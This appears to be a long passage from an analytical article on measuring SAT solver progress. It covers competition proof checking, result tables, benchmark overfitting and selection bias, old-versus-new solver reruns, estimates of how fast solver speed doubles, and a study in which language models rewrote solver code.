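The organisers can easily check a claim that a formula is satisfiable. The solver prints the literals it set to true, and a short program confirms that every clause contains at least one of them. A claim that a formula is unsatisfiable is much harder to check, since no single assignment can show it. Without a certificate, the organisers could catch a false claim only if another solver found a satisfying assignment. A false claim of unsatisfiability is the more dangerous error in verification, because "unsatisfiable" is the answer taken to mean that a program or circuit is correct.

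Solvers in the main track must therefore write a proof as they search. It consists mostly of the clauses the solver has learned, in order, and ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. To check a learned clause, the checker makes all its literals false and applies unit propagation. If this leads to a conflict, the clause follows from the earlier ones. In the eight-variable example from the previous section, the solver learned ¬a ∨ ¬d. The checker sets a and d to true, which forces e by clause 3 and f by clause 4, and this makes clause 5 false. So the learned clause is correct, and the checker did not have to repeat the search that produced it.

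DRAT, the proof format that the 2020 competition required, also permits some clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers need such clauses when they introduce new variables, as the 2023 winner did. If x is new, the original formula does not constrain it, so a clause such as ¬x ∨ a does not follow.

A DRAT checker has to work out which earlier clauses each step depends on. The LRAT format lists those clauses, so the checker mostly just looks them up. In 2020 the organisers used DRAT-trim to check each DRAT proof and translate it into LRAT, then used a second program, cake_lpr, to check the translation. cake_lpr is a verified checker, meaning its developers have given a machine-checked proof that it accepts only correct certificates. It sometimes ran out of time or memory, but it never rejected a proof that DRAT-trim had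 accepted.

The SAT Competition's *Output Format* rules for 2026 let each team choose among several checkers. A solver that uses techniques no checker supports can enter an Experimental Track. According to the *Competition Tracks* page, it can win an award there only by outperforming the leading solvers in the main track.

In 2025 the checking programs had 45,000 seconds for each proof, nine times the solver's time limit. If they did not finish, the instance counted as unsolved and the solver received the full penalty. A solver can therefore be penalised for a correct answer, because the organisers cannot confirm it without a completed check. Such cases are uncommon. In 2024, Heule and colleagues recorded 44 timeouts across three checking programs, from two for GRAT to 25 for VeriPB, and found no incorrect certificates.

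Codel and colleagues remarked in 2025 that checking a proof takes about as long as solving, although checking an LRAT proof is much faster. The current scores do not add the two times together, and they asked whether a future track should. An engineer who needs a certified answer may therefore need about twice the time that the competition results suggest.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

The 2025 main track had 26 solvers and 400 instances. The table gives the top three solvers. Some of the counts of satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances are differences between published counts.

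| Solver | Solved | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 | 173 | 154 | 2,264.73 |
| Kissat-public | 321 | 163 | 158 | 2,423.38 |
| Kissat-VSA | 317 | 157 | 160 | 2,478.45 |

Penalties for the 73 instances the winner failed to solve make up about four-fifths of its total score, while the instances it did solve took about 540 seconds on average. It won because of its results on satisfiable instances. On unsatisfiable instances, the top three solvers ranked in reverse order, and CaDiCaL, which did not reach the top three overall, had the best result, 161. Someone who wants a solver mainly for proving designs correct might therefore choose differently from the main ranking.

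All three solvers are also variants of Kissat. Its main developer, Armin Biere, received an award at the 2026 event for open-source solvers whose code forms the basis of many competition winners, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026). The gaps at the top of the table therefore come mostly from modifications to one program. In 2020, by contrast, the four best solvers had separate code bases, which Froleyks and colleagues noted had not happened for many years.

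In 2026 the winner, Satsuma combined with Kissat, solved 276 instances within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes. That is 51 fewer than the 2025 winner solved, but it does not mean that solvers became worse. SAtRes does not give the total number of instances in the 2026 set, and the organisers had announced only that they would use between 300 and 600. If they kept to that range, the 2026 winner solved between 46 and 92 per cent of the set, compared with 82 per cent for the 2025 winner.

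Even if the totals were equal, the two counts would not be comparable, because the conditions changed as well:

| Year | Computers | Memory limit | Instances (new that year) | Solved by winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | StarExec | 128 GB | 400 (300) | 264 |
| 2024 | StarExec | 128 GB | 400 (195) | 306 |
| 2025 | LMU Munich | 30 GB | 400 (184) | 327 |
| 2026 | HoreKa, Karlsruhe | 32 GB | 300–600 announced | 276 |

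The 2024 competition was the last to use StarExec, a computing cluster shared by many research communities. The move to Munich cut the available memory by more than three-quarters. Codel and colleagues report that several runs crashed when they reached 20 GB while reading very large instances or checking very large proofs. Some of those runs might have succeeded on the old machines. In 2026 the organisers changed computers again and planned to run eight instances at once on each machine, which can affect speed if the runs compete for memory.

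The number of solved instances rises from 264 to 306 to 327 out of 400 in the first three rows, but the instances changed each time, which alone can shift the count considerably. In the reruns by Biere and colleagues, the 2005 winner solved 38 fewer of the 2023 instances than of the 2022 ones, a difference almost as large as the increase from 2020 to 2024. Better solvers probably explain part of the rise, but measuring how much requires running old and new solvers on the same instances and the same machines.

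Comparisons over longer periods have further problems. Biere (2023) notes that the main set grew from 100 instances in 2002 to 300 in 2011 and 400 from 2019, and that proofs have since become mandatory. Counts of solved instances from the early years may therefore include "unsatisfiable" answers that nobody checked.

### Tuning to familiar instances

Instances from past competitions are public, and developers adjust their solvers until they do well on them. Some of these adjustments may help only on those instances, a problem known as overfitting. One safeguard is cross-validation, in which researchers tune a program on one part of the data and test it on another. Biere and Heule, in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, write that SAT researchers rarely use it. (CNF, or conjunctive normal form, is the technical name for a formula made of clauses.)

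The organisers address this mainly by including new instances every year. Froleyks and colleagues provide some evidence that reusing older instances did not distort the 2020 ranking. That year a "No-Limits" track admitted closed-source solvers and combinations of other teams' solvers. Because such an entry could have looked up stored answers to old instances, the organisers scored this track on the new instances only. All the main-track solvers were included, and the top places were the same as in the main track. This is reassuring but not a very strict test, since new instances made up three-quarters of the main set.

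Asking competitors for instances also lets a team submit formulas that suit its own solver. Biere and colleagues suspected that some teams did so in 2023. The rules encourage this to some extent, because at least ten of a team's instances must be ones that its solver can handle in an hour. That is less than the competition's time limit, so the team can expect to solve them if the organisers select them. A limit of 20 instances per participant keeps each contribution to at most 5 per cent of a set of 400. But only six instances separated first and second place in 2025, so a single contribution could still decide the order.

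The organisers have made instance selection more transparent. On 17 March 2026, about a month before submissions closed, the SAT Competition (2026) published the program that compiles the instance set. The competition also created separate categories for solvers that AI systems had written or tuned. These solvers could not win the regular prizes.

### Selection by difficulty

Organisers need instances of suitable difficulty, because an instance that every solver finishes in a second, or that none finishes, does not help rank them. The SAT-Race (2006) used only instances that at least one of the previous year's ten best solvers had solved. It could therefore show that a new solver was faster on problems that were already solvable, but not that it could solve problems that all ten had failed to solve.

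The 2020 filter instead removed new instances that MiniSat solved in less than ten minutes. Froleyks and colleagues say they wanted enough hard instances to distinguish the best solvers without running the competing solvers during selection. They call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and note that it was much stricter than the one-minute threshold they had given participants, so a team could submit an instance that met the rules and still have it removed.

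This filter is reasonable for ranking the solvers of a single year, but it biases comparisons with older ones. MiniSat could get credit for a new 2020 instance only if it took between ten minutes and the 83-minute limit to solve it. The formulas it handled well were missing, and any older solver with similar strengths would be at the same disadvantage. A comparison on these instances would make the gap between MiniSat and Kissat look larger than it is on the full range of formulas that engineers produce. For the same reason, the share of competition instances a solver completes is a poor guide to the share of everyday formulas it can complete.

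### Duplicates and families

A set can also contain the same problem more than once. Two instances are isomorphic if renaming variables, swapping some variables with their negations, or reordering clauses and literals turns one into the other. In *Efficient Identification of Isomorphic SAT Instances*, Iser and Gehm (2026) developed a way to find such duplicates and applied it to 31,459 instances, many from past competitions.

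The program starts by giving every literal the same label. It computes a label for each clause from the labels of its literals, then a new label for each literal from the labels of its negation and the clauses that contain it. As it repeats this, literals that play different roles in the formula tend to acquire different labels. Finally, it condenses all the labels into a single number. Isomorphic formulas always get the same number, but non-isomorphic formulas occasionally do too, so the program may slightly overcount duplicates.

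| Track | Instances listed | Distinct instances |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 Industrial | 323 | 122 |
| 2005 Industrial | 212 | 135 |
| 2016 Agile | 5,000 | 1,579 |
| 2019 Main | 400 | 397 |
| 2022 Main | 400 | 396 |

In the 2004 set, a solver that could handle one frequently copied formula got credit for it many times. The recent main tracks hardly have this problem, but in 2024 the organisers banned isomorphic submissions and promised participants a program to detect them. Iser and Gehm's method is now part of the database that the organisers use to select instances.

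Instances that are similar but not isomorphic are harder to deal with. A program that generates timetabling problems can produce thousands of different formulas with much the same structure, and a technique that works on one will often work on most of them. Limits per participant reduce the effect, but several people may submit instances from the same field. In 2020, for example, three authors together contributed 34 cryptography instances.

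### Renaming the variables

Isomorphic instances are equally hard in principle, but a solver may take much longer on one than on another because its choices depend partly on the order of variables and clauses in the file. In *The Role of a Skeptic Agent in Testing and Benchmarking*, Brglez, Li and Stallmann (2002) tested this by renaming variables, reversing some signs and reordering clauses to make 32 scrambled versions of each formula. They argued that a good solver should take roughly the same time on all of them.

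In practice the times varied widely. For some solvers the slowest version of a formula took only twice as long as the fastest, but for others the ratio exceeded 1,000. Two of their formulas were pigeonhole problems, with eight and ten holes. The table compares Chaff with an older solver called SATO:

| Formula | Solver | Original version | Average of scrambled versions | Range of scrambled versions |
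|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 holes | Chaff | 1.25 s | 16.2 s | 9.49–26.3 s |
| | SATO | 6.76 s | 1.92 s | 1.43–2.60 s |
| 10 holes | Chaff | 47.1 s | 451 s | 320–736 s |
| | SATO | 98.8 s | 181 s | 158–206 s |

Chaff is faster both times on the original files, but SATO is faster both times on the scrambled versions. On the scrambled eight-hole problem, even the slowest SATO run is much faster than the fastest Chaff run. Timing each solver once on the original files would have led to the wrong conclusion about which is better at pigeonhole problems.

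Early competitions scrambled their instances for this reason, but the organisers later stopped. Biere and Heule explain that the original variable order often reflects the structure of the underlying problem, which helps a solver make good early decisions. Real users keep that order, so scrambling puts solvers at a disadvantage they would not normally face. Some people also claimed that scrambling hurt the better solvers' performance more.

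Biere and Heule expected scrambling to have a smaller effect on current solvers, which have become considerably more robust since 2003. Using a new method that can scramble a formula slightly or thoroughly, they found that scrambling still had a substantial effect on individual solvers but, to their surprise, little effect on the rankings. Over hundreds of instances, gains and losses from a lucky or unlucky order seem largely to cancel out. A competition ranking is therefore more reliable than any single running time in it. If a new solver is reported to be a thousand times faster on a particular formula, the difference may depend partly on the order of the file. Biere and Heule also concluded that scrambling alone would not make competitions robust.

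### The Dagstuhl seminar on competitions

In October 2025, organisers of 15 automated reasoning contests, including the SAT Competition and its counterpart for SMT solvers, met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The participants agreed that no universal method guarantees a fair and robust competition, according to *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, a report by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues. Good practice depends on the purpose of the contest, so organisers should explain their choices and publish the trade-offs.

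A panel on benchmarks found that existing sets are often biased towards problems that current tools already handle well, or towards the interests of a few contributors, and that they may not represent real tasks. Different mixtures of instances produce different rankings, and reusing the same instances encourages overfitting. The panel warned that a competition can then become a narrow "examination" rather than a meaningful evaluation. It recommended that researchers receive academic credit for collecting good instances and that they publish complete results, including negative ones.

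The participants also warned that too much emphasis on the "best" result can fix in advance what "progress" should look like and hold back long-term research. Under PAR-2, a developer gains by making a solver faster on formulas like those already in the set. A new approach that is slower on most of them gains little, even if it can solve a few that no other solver can.

Lars Kotthoff presented the Shapley value, from game theory, as an alternative way to give solvers credit. It measures how much a solver adds, on average, across all possible groups of other solvers. A near-copy of an existing solver gets little credit for results that the original already achieves, and a solver with a small but unusual strength gets more. A version of the measure also accounts for when each solver appeared, so a pioneering solver keeps the credit for what it added at the time. Applied to the SAT Competition,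 the Shapley value would give different results from a ranking in which three variants of Kissat take the top places.

One question the seminar left open was how to avoid running more or less the same instances every year. New instances make overfitting harder, but they also make it impossible to compare scores directly across years.

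## Old and new solvers run on the same machines

Two groups of researchers got old solvers working again and ran them alongside new ones. Both found a large improvement over about two decades, but their results do not give a reliable doubling time. Other experiments suggest that some of the improvement disappears when a program calls a solver many times in a row, as many verification tools do.

### The SAT Museum

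Biere and colleagues assembled the larger collection, which they call the SAT Museum. They looked for the code of every competition winner since 2002 and added two older solvers, GRASP and Boehm1. Boehm1 won the first SAT competition in 1992. Many download links no longer worked, so they wrote to the original developers, some of whom searched their old computers.

Old code often runs incorrectly on modern machines. Some solvers silently truncated clauses longer than a fixed limit, so they solved a different formula. Others did not work properly as 64-bit programs. The patches for the whole collection total nearly 10,000 lines. After these repairs, no two solvers contradicted each other on any instance.

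Every solver ran on the same type of machine, with an Intel processor from 2016, and had 5,000 seconds and 127 GB of memory for each instance. The 2023 paper covers the competition sets from 2002, 2011, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. In their 2024 talk, Biere and colleagues added the sets from 2004 and 2023 and the 5,355 instances of the 2022 Anniversary Track. The table shows how many instances some of the solvers finished.

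| Solver | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 14 | 51 | 831 |
| GRASP (1997) | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 77 | 62 | 2,142 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 147 | 125 | 2,700 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Glucose (2012) | 201 | 156 | 3,199 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
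| MapleSAT (2019) | 245 | 203 | 3,703 |
| Kissat (2020) | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat (2021) | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Newer solvers generally do better on every set, but progress is uneven. Biere and colleagues found that most yearly gains are small, with larger jumps every three to five years. On the 2022 set, the number of instances solved rose from 77 to 190 between 2003 and 2008, then only to 205 by 2014. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237. Kissat then solved 31 more than the 2019 winner, largely because of techniques for finding satisfying assignments.

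An older solver sometimes beats a newer one. A version of CaDiCaL from 2019 solved 256 instances of the 2023 set, more than the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022, although all three had beaten it on the 2022 set. GRASP solved fewer instances than Boehm1 on all three sets in the table, even though GRASP introduced clause learning and Boehm1 lacks it. Clause learning became far more effective once Chaff sped up propagation and the choice of variables.

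Some of the oldest solvers also failed for reasons other than slow search. On the 2022 set, a 2004 version of zChaff, a successor to Chaff, solved 32 instances and ran out of time on 283. The other 85 runs ended before the time limit without an answer. Those failures reflect the old code's trouble with modern files, not its search speed. The original Chaff's 353 failures were all timeouts.

### Possible bias in the Museum's results

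One of the two threats to validity that Biere and colleagues name, pointed out by a reviewer, is that all four of them have a stake in the SAT Competition as organisers or participants, and so have an interest in finding that solvers improve. They respond that their experiments were careful and extensive, and they have published the solvers, patches and log files so that others can check the results.

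The other threat is overfitting to past competition instances, which gives newer solvers an advantage on those sets. For example, the 2022 winner is a modified version of the 2021 winner, and it did better on the 2021 instances, which its developers could use for testing. On the 2022 instances, which neither team had seen, it solved 281 and the 2021 winner solved 284. A difference of three instances is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single year's improvement can come partly from tuning.

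Tuning cannot explain the longer trend. No solver from 2021 or earlier could have been tuned on the 2022 set, and the number of instances solved on that set rises from 47 for Chaff to 284 for Kissat. Laurent Simon, a co-founder of the modern competition series, argued at a workshop that the way organisers select instances could still favour newer solvers. He suggested that the trend might not appear on the 2011 set. Biere and colleagues ran the solvers on that set and found the same progress.

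The Museum's data show mixed progress on unsatisfiable instances, which matter most for verification. Between Lingeling in 2014 and Kissat in 2021, the number of satisfiable instances solved in the Anniversary set rose by 394, from 1,538 to 1,932, while the number of unsatisfiable instances solved rose by only 89, from 1,932 to 2,021. But on the 2022 set, the gains were almost equal, at 40 satisfiable and 39 unsatisfiable instances. The Anniversary set consists of instances from past competitions, and older solvers may already have solved most of the unsatisfiable ones that are feasible to solve.

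### The dispute over a "breakthrough"

Biere and colleagues built the Museum partly to answer a claim that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in SAT solving in close to two decades. They attribute the claim to João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who wrote GRASP, citing a talk by Marques-Silva in 2019 and a seminar by Sakallah in 2023. They conclude that their results disprove the claim.

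The results rule out stagnation but are less decisive about breakthroughs, which could mean either total progress or a single idea that transforms the field. On the Anniversary set, the number of instances solved rose by 1,347 in the six years from GRASP to BerkMin, or about 225 a year. In the next 18 years, up to Kissat in 2021, it rose by 1,811, or about 100 a year. The later instances were presumably harder to solve, so the slowdown may be smaller than these figures suggest. The ablation studies found no recent technique with an effect comparable to that of clause learning or VSIDS. Solvers may therefore have improved enormously since 2003 without any single invention since then accounting for most of the improvement.

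A trend made up of many small additions may be steadier than one that depends on rare inventions, but it may also slow as developers run out of additions that help.

### The Time Leap Challenge

The Museum keeps the hardware fixed, so it cannot show how solver progress compares with hardware progress. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the two by running old and new solvers on an old and a new computer and counting how many instances each combination solved.

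The old computer had a Pentium III processor from 1999, running at 467 MHz. It was the oldest machine the researchers could find that could still run a modern operating system and modern solvers. The new one, from 2019, had a base speed of 2.6 GHz. The old solvers were GRASP (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSAT (2019). Each run was limited to 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory, about what a typical computer had in 2002.

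The comparison used 200 instances that other researchers had sampled from the 2009 competition and the 2012 SAT Challenge. Many recent competition instances would have been too large for the old computer. Using older instances probably helped the old solvers, since it left out the huge formulas that modern solvers are built to handle. But the developers of the new solvers had had years to tune them on instances from these events.

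Fichte and colleagues later corrected the experiment. The table shows the original and corrected results. Each figure is the share of the 200 instances solved, averaged over the three solvers in a group.

| Combination | 2020 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, old computer | 26.3% | 21% |
| Old solvers, new computer | 40.0% | 45% |
| New solvers, old computer | 46.8% | 46% |
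| New solvers, new computer | 95.5% | 93% |

In the 2020 version, the new computer alone added 13.7 percentage points and the new solvers alone added 20.5, for a sum of 34.2. Changing both added 69.2 points, about twice that sum. In the corrected version, the separate gains are about 24 and 25 points, and the combined gain is 72.

A time limit can produce this effect even if the two improvements are independent. Suppose an instance takes 50,000 seconds with the old solver on the old computer. The new computer and the new solver each make it ten times faster. Either change alone reduces the time to 5,000 seconds, still over the 900-second limit, but both together reduce it to 500. The instance then counts towards the combined gain but towards neither of the separate ones. The total improvement in the counts therefore cannot be split into a hardware share and a software share.

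A solver's performance may also depend on the hardware, because developers tune modern solvers for modern machines. MapleSAT won the 2019 competition, but on the old computer it solved only 72 instances in the corrected version, compared with 105 for Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that MapleSAT's data structures depend on the large caches (fast built-in memory) of newer processors.

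Better algorithms can also benefit more from faster hardware. Fichte and colleagues tested several solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in the same style, without machine-specific optimizations. His DPLL solver, which does not learn clauses, solved six instances on each computer. His CDCL solver solved 30 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

### Wrong answers and a corrected version

In the 2020 experiment, Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct, and Biere and colleagues found that some were wrong. On one formula, zChaff reported "satisfiable" within 0.1 seconds without making any decisions, and GRASP gave the same answer. The formula is unsatisfiable, as other solvers found, but the experiment credited both old solvers with solving it. Biere and colleagues found several more contradictions, called the experiment "bogus", and criticised it for using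 few solvers and an unusual set of instances. They said that removing the wrong answers would make the new solvers look much better.

In the corrected version of the paper, dated February 2021, Fichte and colleagues did check the solvers' answers. They removed zChaff because it gave nine wrong answers, and GRASP because of a fault in the code that reads the input file, and replaced them with two solvers from 2003, Forklift and Jerusat. They also ran the new computer at a lower, fixed speed to make the experiment easier to reproduce.

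The correction nearly eliminated the new solvers' lead. In the corrected version, the new solvers on the old computer solved 105, 100 and 72 instances, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 105, 96 and 71. If each group is treated as a virtual best solver, which solves every instance that any of its members can solve, the old solvers lead 134 to 124. In the 2020 version, the two groups tied at 124.

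The choice of replacements probably explains much of this. GRASP had solved 76 instances on the new computer in the 2020 version, while Forklift solved 105. All the old solvers in the corrected version date from 2003, when clause learning, watched literals and VSIDS were already available. The corrected experiment therefore compares 20 years of hardware progress with only 13 to 16 years of solver progress, and leaves out the earlier period when solvers improved fastest.

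Fichte and colleagues conclude in both versions that progress in algorithms has had "at least as much impact" as progress in hardware. The corrected figures are consistent with the two having had roughly equal impact. In their 2023 article in *Communications of the ACM*, they write that algorithmic progress "dominates", a stronger claim than either version supports. That article cites the 2020 version and does not give the corrected figures.

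### Incremental solving and bit-vector problems

The Museum and the Time Leap Challenge both gave each solver one formula at a time. Many applications instead send a solver a long series of formulas, each slightly different from the last. In incremental solving, the solver keeps the clauses it learned from one formula and reuses them on the next. Fichte and colleagues mention IC3, a verification method that uses incremental solving to check which states a system can reach. IC3 can prove that the system never enters a bad state.

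Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT*, asked whether recent improvements also help with incremental solving. Kissat, the 2020 winner, had no incremental mode, so they adapted the solver that came second. They added switches for its main techniques so that they could recreate the state of the art in each year from 2016 to 2020 within one program. They also tested Glucose 3 (2013) and MiniSat 2.2 (2008), which many applications still used.

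They first checked the adapted solver on 1,550 ordinary competition instances from 2017 to 2020, with a limit of 5,000 seconds:

| Solver | Solved | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat 2.2 | 603 | 356 | 247 |
| Glucose 3 | 666 | 325 | 341 |
| Adapted solver, 2016 techniques | 849 | 465 | 384 |
| Adapted solver, 2019 techniques | 889 | 474 | 415 |
| Adapted solver, 2020 techniques | 978 | 586 | 392 |

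These results confirm the usual picture of progress, and the versions performed about as well as the real competition solvers of those years. The last step, which added local search, is a warning for verification because the solver then solved 112 more satisfiable instances but 23 fewer unsatisfiable ones.

Kochemazov and colleagues then used six applications from the competition's 2020 incremental track, with 50 instances each. The 2020 version solved nine more instances than the 2019 version in an application that finds the longest path in a graph. In each of the other five applications, the numbers they solved differed by at most one. Kochemazov and colleagues note that most of the instances were too easy, and that MiniSat crashed on many runs in two of the applications.

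They also tested applications outside the competition, including MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. According to Biere and colleagues, the winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat on these applications, except on two families of instances. Kochemazov and colleagues concluded that most recent improvements have no positive effect on overall performance when a program uses the solver incrementally.

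One possible reason is that each query in a series may take only a fraction of a second. Techniques that simplify a formula save more time than they take in a long search, but may not in a short query. If so, developers could recover some of the benefit by adapting these techniques to incremental use. Biere and colleagues point to a later study in which CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin on another incremental task, finding the variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. The evidence therefore shows that competition results can overstate progress in incremental solving, but not that this progress has stopped.

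The authors' backgrounds also matter. Marques-Silva co-wrote the critical study and is one of the two researchers who deny that there has been a recent breakthrough. Two of the CaDiCaL study's three authors also worked on the Museum.

Progress in competitions did carry over to bit-vector problems, which involve fixed-width machine integers and are common in software verification. Biere and colleagues report that in 2020 Dutertre compared MiniSat with various solvers from 2019 on such problems. He found that the newer solvers were better than MiniSat, but that their ranking differed from the competition's. The second-best solver in one ranking came only seventh in the other.

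### Looking for a doubling time

If solver progress resembles Moore's law, it should be possible to say how often performance doubles. The number of solved instances cannot provide this figure, as a comparison of Chaff (2001) and Kissat (2021) makes clear. If a count grows from n₀ to n₁ in t years at a constant rate, its doubling time is t / log₂(n₁/n₀). The Museum's data for these two solvers give three different answers:

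| Instance set | Chaff | Kissat | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | 284 | 7.7 years |
| 2023 | 87 | 223 | 14.7 years |
| Anniversary | 1,715 | 3,953 | 16.6 years |

Every row uses the same solvers, machine and time limit. Only the instances differ, yet the doubling time varies by more than a factor of two. When a set has many easy instances, the old solver already solves many of them, so progress looks slow.

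Running times are a better basis for comparison because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning. An old solver has no running time on the instances it failed to solve, but the totals that Biere and colleagues give are still enough to calculate a minimum speed-up.

On the 2004 set, the 2004 version of zChaff solved 113 instances within the limit. If its instances are put in order from quickest to slowest, the 114th would therefore take it more than 5,000 seconds. Kissat (2020) solved 264 instances in a total of 75,191 seconds. In Kissat's own order, the instances from the 114th to the 264th number 151, and none was quicker than the 114th. The 114th can therefore have taken at most 75,191 / 151 seconds, or about 498. At this point in the order, Kissat is at least 5,000 / 498 times as fast as zChaff, which is about ten times. (Three of zChaff's failures were not timeouts, but counting them as solved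 would barely change the result.)

A tenfold speed-up in 16 years corresponds to a doubling time of 16 / log₂ 10, or about 4.8 years. Since the speed-up is a minimum, this doubling time is a maximum. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Old solver | New solver | Instance set | Speed-up at least | Doubling time at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zChaff (2004) | Kissat (2020) | 2004 | 10 | 4.8 years |
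| MiniSat (2008) | Kissat (2020) | 2004 | 3.6 | 6.5 years |
| Chaff (2001) | Kissat (2021) | Anniversary | 5.9 | 7.8 years |
| Chaff (2001) | Kissat (2021) | 2022 | 4.5 | 9.3 years |

The true speed-ups could be far larger. If zChaff needed a year to solve its 114th instance, the factor would be over 60,000, and the data would be the same. The results neither confirm nor exclude that solvers doubled in speed every two years, which would have made them 256 times faster between 2004 and 2020.

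Using only instances that both solvers finished would give exact ratios, but it would leave out the instances on which progress has been greatest. Letting the old solver run until it finished would include them, but some runs might take too long to be practical. The calculation above also orders each solver's instances separately, so zChaff's 114th instance may not be the same formula as Kissat's. A single doubling time would still hide the long flat periods and sudden jumps in the Museum's results.

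The corrected version of The Time Leap Challenge reports that replacing solvers from 2003 with those from 2016 and 2019 helped about as much as replacing a 1999 computer with a 2019 one. The newer processor's clock speed was 5.6 times that of the older one, and newer processors also do more in each cycle, so the real gain was probably larger. However, it was probably much smaller than the thousandfold increase that doubling every two years would produce in 20 years, because a solver that runs on a single core cannot use most of the extra transistors. By this rough measure, solvers kept pace with the speed of a single core, which is a weaker claim than keeping pace with Moore's law.

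In her 2013 survey of progress in algorithms, Grace estimated that performance in the SAT competitions of the preceding years had improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year, depending on the type of problem. At these rates, performance doubles in about 14 and 5 years respectively. She also noted that gains varied widely between individual problems, and that comparisons on problems chosen afterwards showed faster progress. The minimum speed-ups in the table above amount to 8 to 16 per cent a year, which suggests that the true rate on these sets was in the upper part of her range or above it.

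### Solvers rewritten by language models

Human developers wrote all the solvers discussed so far. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models rewrite the code of a SAT solver. Most of the paper's authors work at the chip company NVIDIA.

SATLUTION started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and improved them over 70 cycles. In each cycle, one language model analyzed the previous results and planned a change, and another edited the code. The system then compiled the new solver, checked its answers and proofs, and ran it on that competition's 400 instances, using 800 computing nodes.

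Both models are versions of Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. They also follow written rules about planning, programming and testing. People wrote the initial rules, and the system revises them as it works. Yu and colleagues report that versions of the system without the initial rules consistently did worse.

The system discarded eleven of the solvers it produced because they crashed on some instances, four because they failed correctness tests, and nine because they were significantly slower than earlier versions. Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles and then slowed, but after about 50 cycles the new solvers began to beat the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 instances.

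The more important test used the 2025 instances, which had played no part in the process. Yu and colleagues ran their solvers and the top two from the 2025 competition on their own computers:

| Solver | Solved in the researchers' runs | Official competition result |
|---|---|---|
| Three best SATLUTION solvers | 347, 345 and 344 | Not entered |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (first in 2025) | 334 | 327 |
| Kissat-public (second in 2025) | 331 | 321 |

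The best SATLUTION solver solved 13 more instances than the competition winner, or about 3 per cent of the set. This lead is larger than the gap between first and second place, but much smaller than the 31-instance gap between the 2019 and 2020 winners on the Museum's 2022 set. If Yu and colleagues chose their three best solvers by looking at the 2025 results, part of the lead may be luck.

The paper describes this as an official 2025 competition result, but it comes from the researchers' own runs afterwards. In 2026 the competition introduced separate categories for solvers that AI systems have written or tuned. Organisers can now test such solvers independently, on instances that nobody could have used to select the solvers.

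## What a faster solver buys: larger problems, more processors and formulas that stay hard

Suppose solvers become 1,024 times as fast as they are now, which is ten doublings. This would take 20 years if speed doubled every two years, and 48 years if it doubled every 4.8 years, the lowest of the upper limits calculated in the previous section. How much larger a problem an engineer could then verify depends on how fast running time grows with problem size.

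### From speed to size

Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of steps in bounded model checking, and suppose that n = 200 is the largest size today's solver can handle within the time limit. A solver 1,024 times faster can handle any size that takes today's solver up to 1,024 times the limit.

If the running time is proportional to 2^(n/10), it doubles each time n rises by 10, so a 1,024-fold speedup (ten doublings) raises the largest feasible n by 100. If the time is proportional to n³, the same speedup multiplies the largest feasible n by about 10.1, the cube root of 1,024.

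| Running time grows as | Largest n today | Largest n with the faster solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(n/10) | 200 | 300 |
| n³ | 200 | about 2,016 |
| n | 200 | 204,800 |

In the exponential case, the engineer gains 100 steps whatever the starting point. If solver speed doubles every two years, the engineer can add five steps a year, so the feasible size grows only linearly while speed grows exponentially. At the same rate of progress, the feasible size doubles every six years in the cubic case and every two years in the linear case.

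Real formulas include all three kinds. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) timed CaDiCaL on formulas covering up to 100 steps of each of 766 circuits from a hardware model checking competition. They then checked whether a linear, polynomial or exponential curve best fitted each circuit's times, and repeated the study with a DPLL solver, which does not learn clauses.

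| Growth of running time | Circuits, CaDiCaL | Circuits, DPLL solver |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial, faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclear | 17 | 89 |

With CaDiCaL, a much faster computer would allow far deeper checks on 601 of the 766 circuits, but only slightly deeper ones on most of the rest. The comparison with DPLL suggests that, for many circuits, clause learning changed the type of growth in running time as depth increases. At large enough depths, such a change saves more time than any fixed speed-up, but running times on a fixed set of instances do not reveal it.

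The labels are statistical and describe only the depths that the solver reached before the time limit, so a circuit's times could grow differently at greater depths. Zhang and colleagues switched off simplification and the deletion of learned clauses to study the basic method on its own. Switching deletion back on left 730 of the 766 labels unchanged. For one circuit, the solving time grew exponentially when the number of steps was odd and linearly when it was even, which they could not explain.

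### Pigeonhole formulas and the limits of resolution

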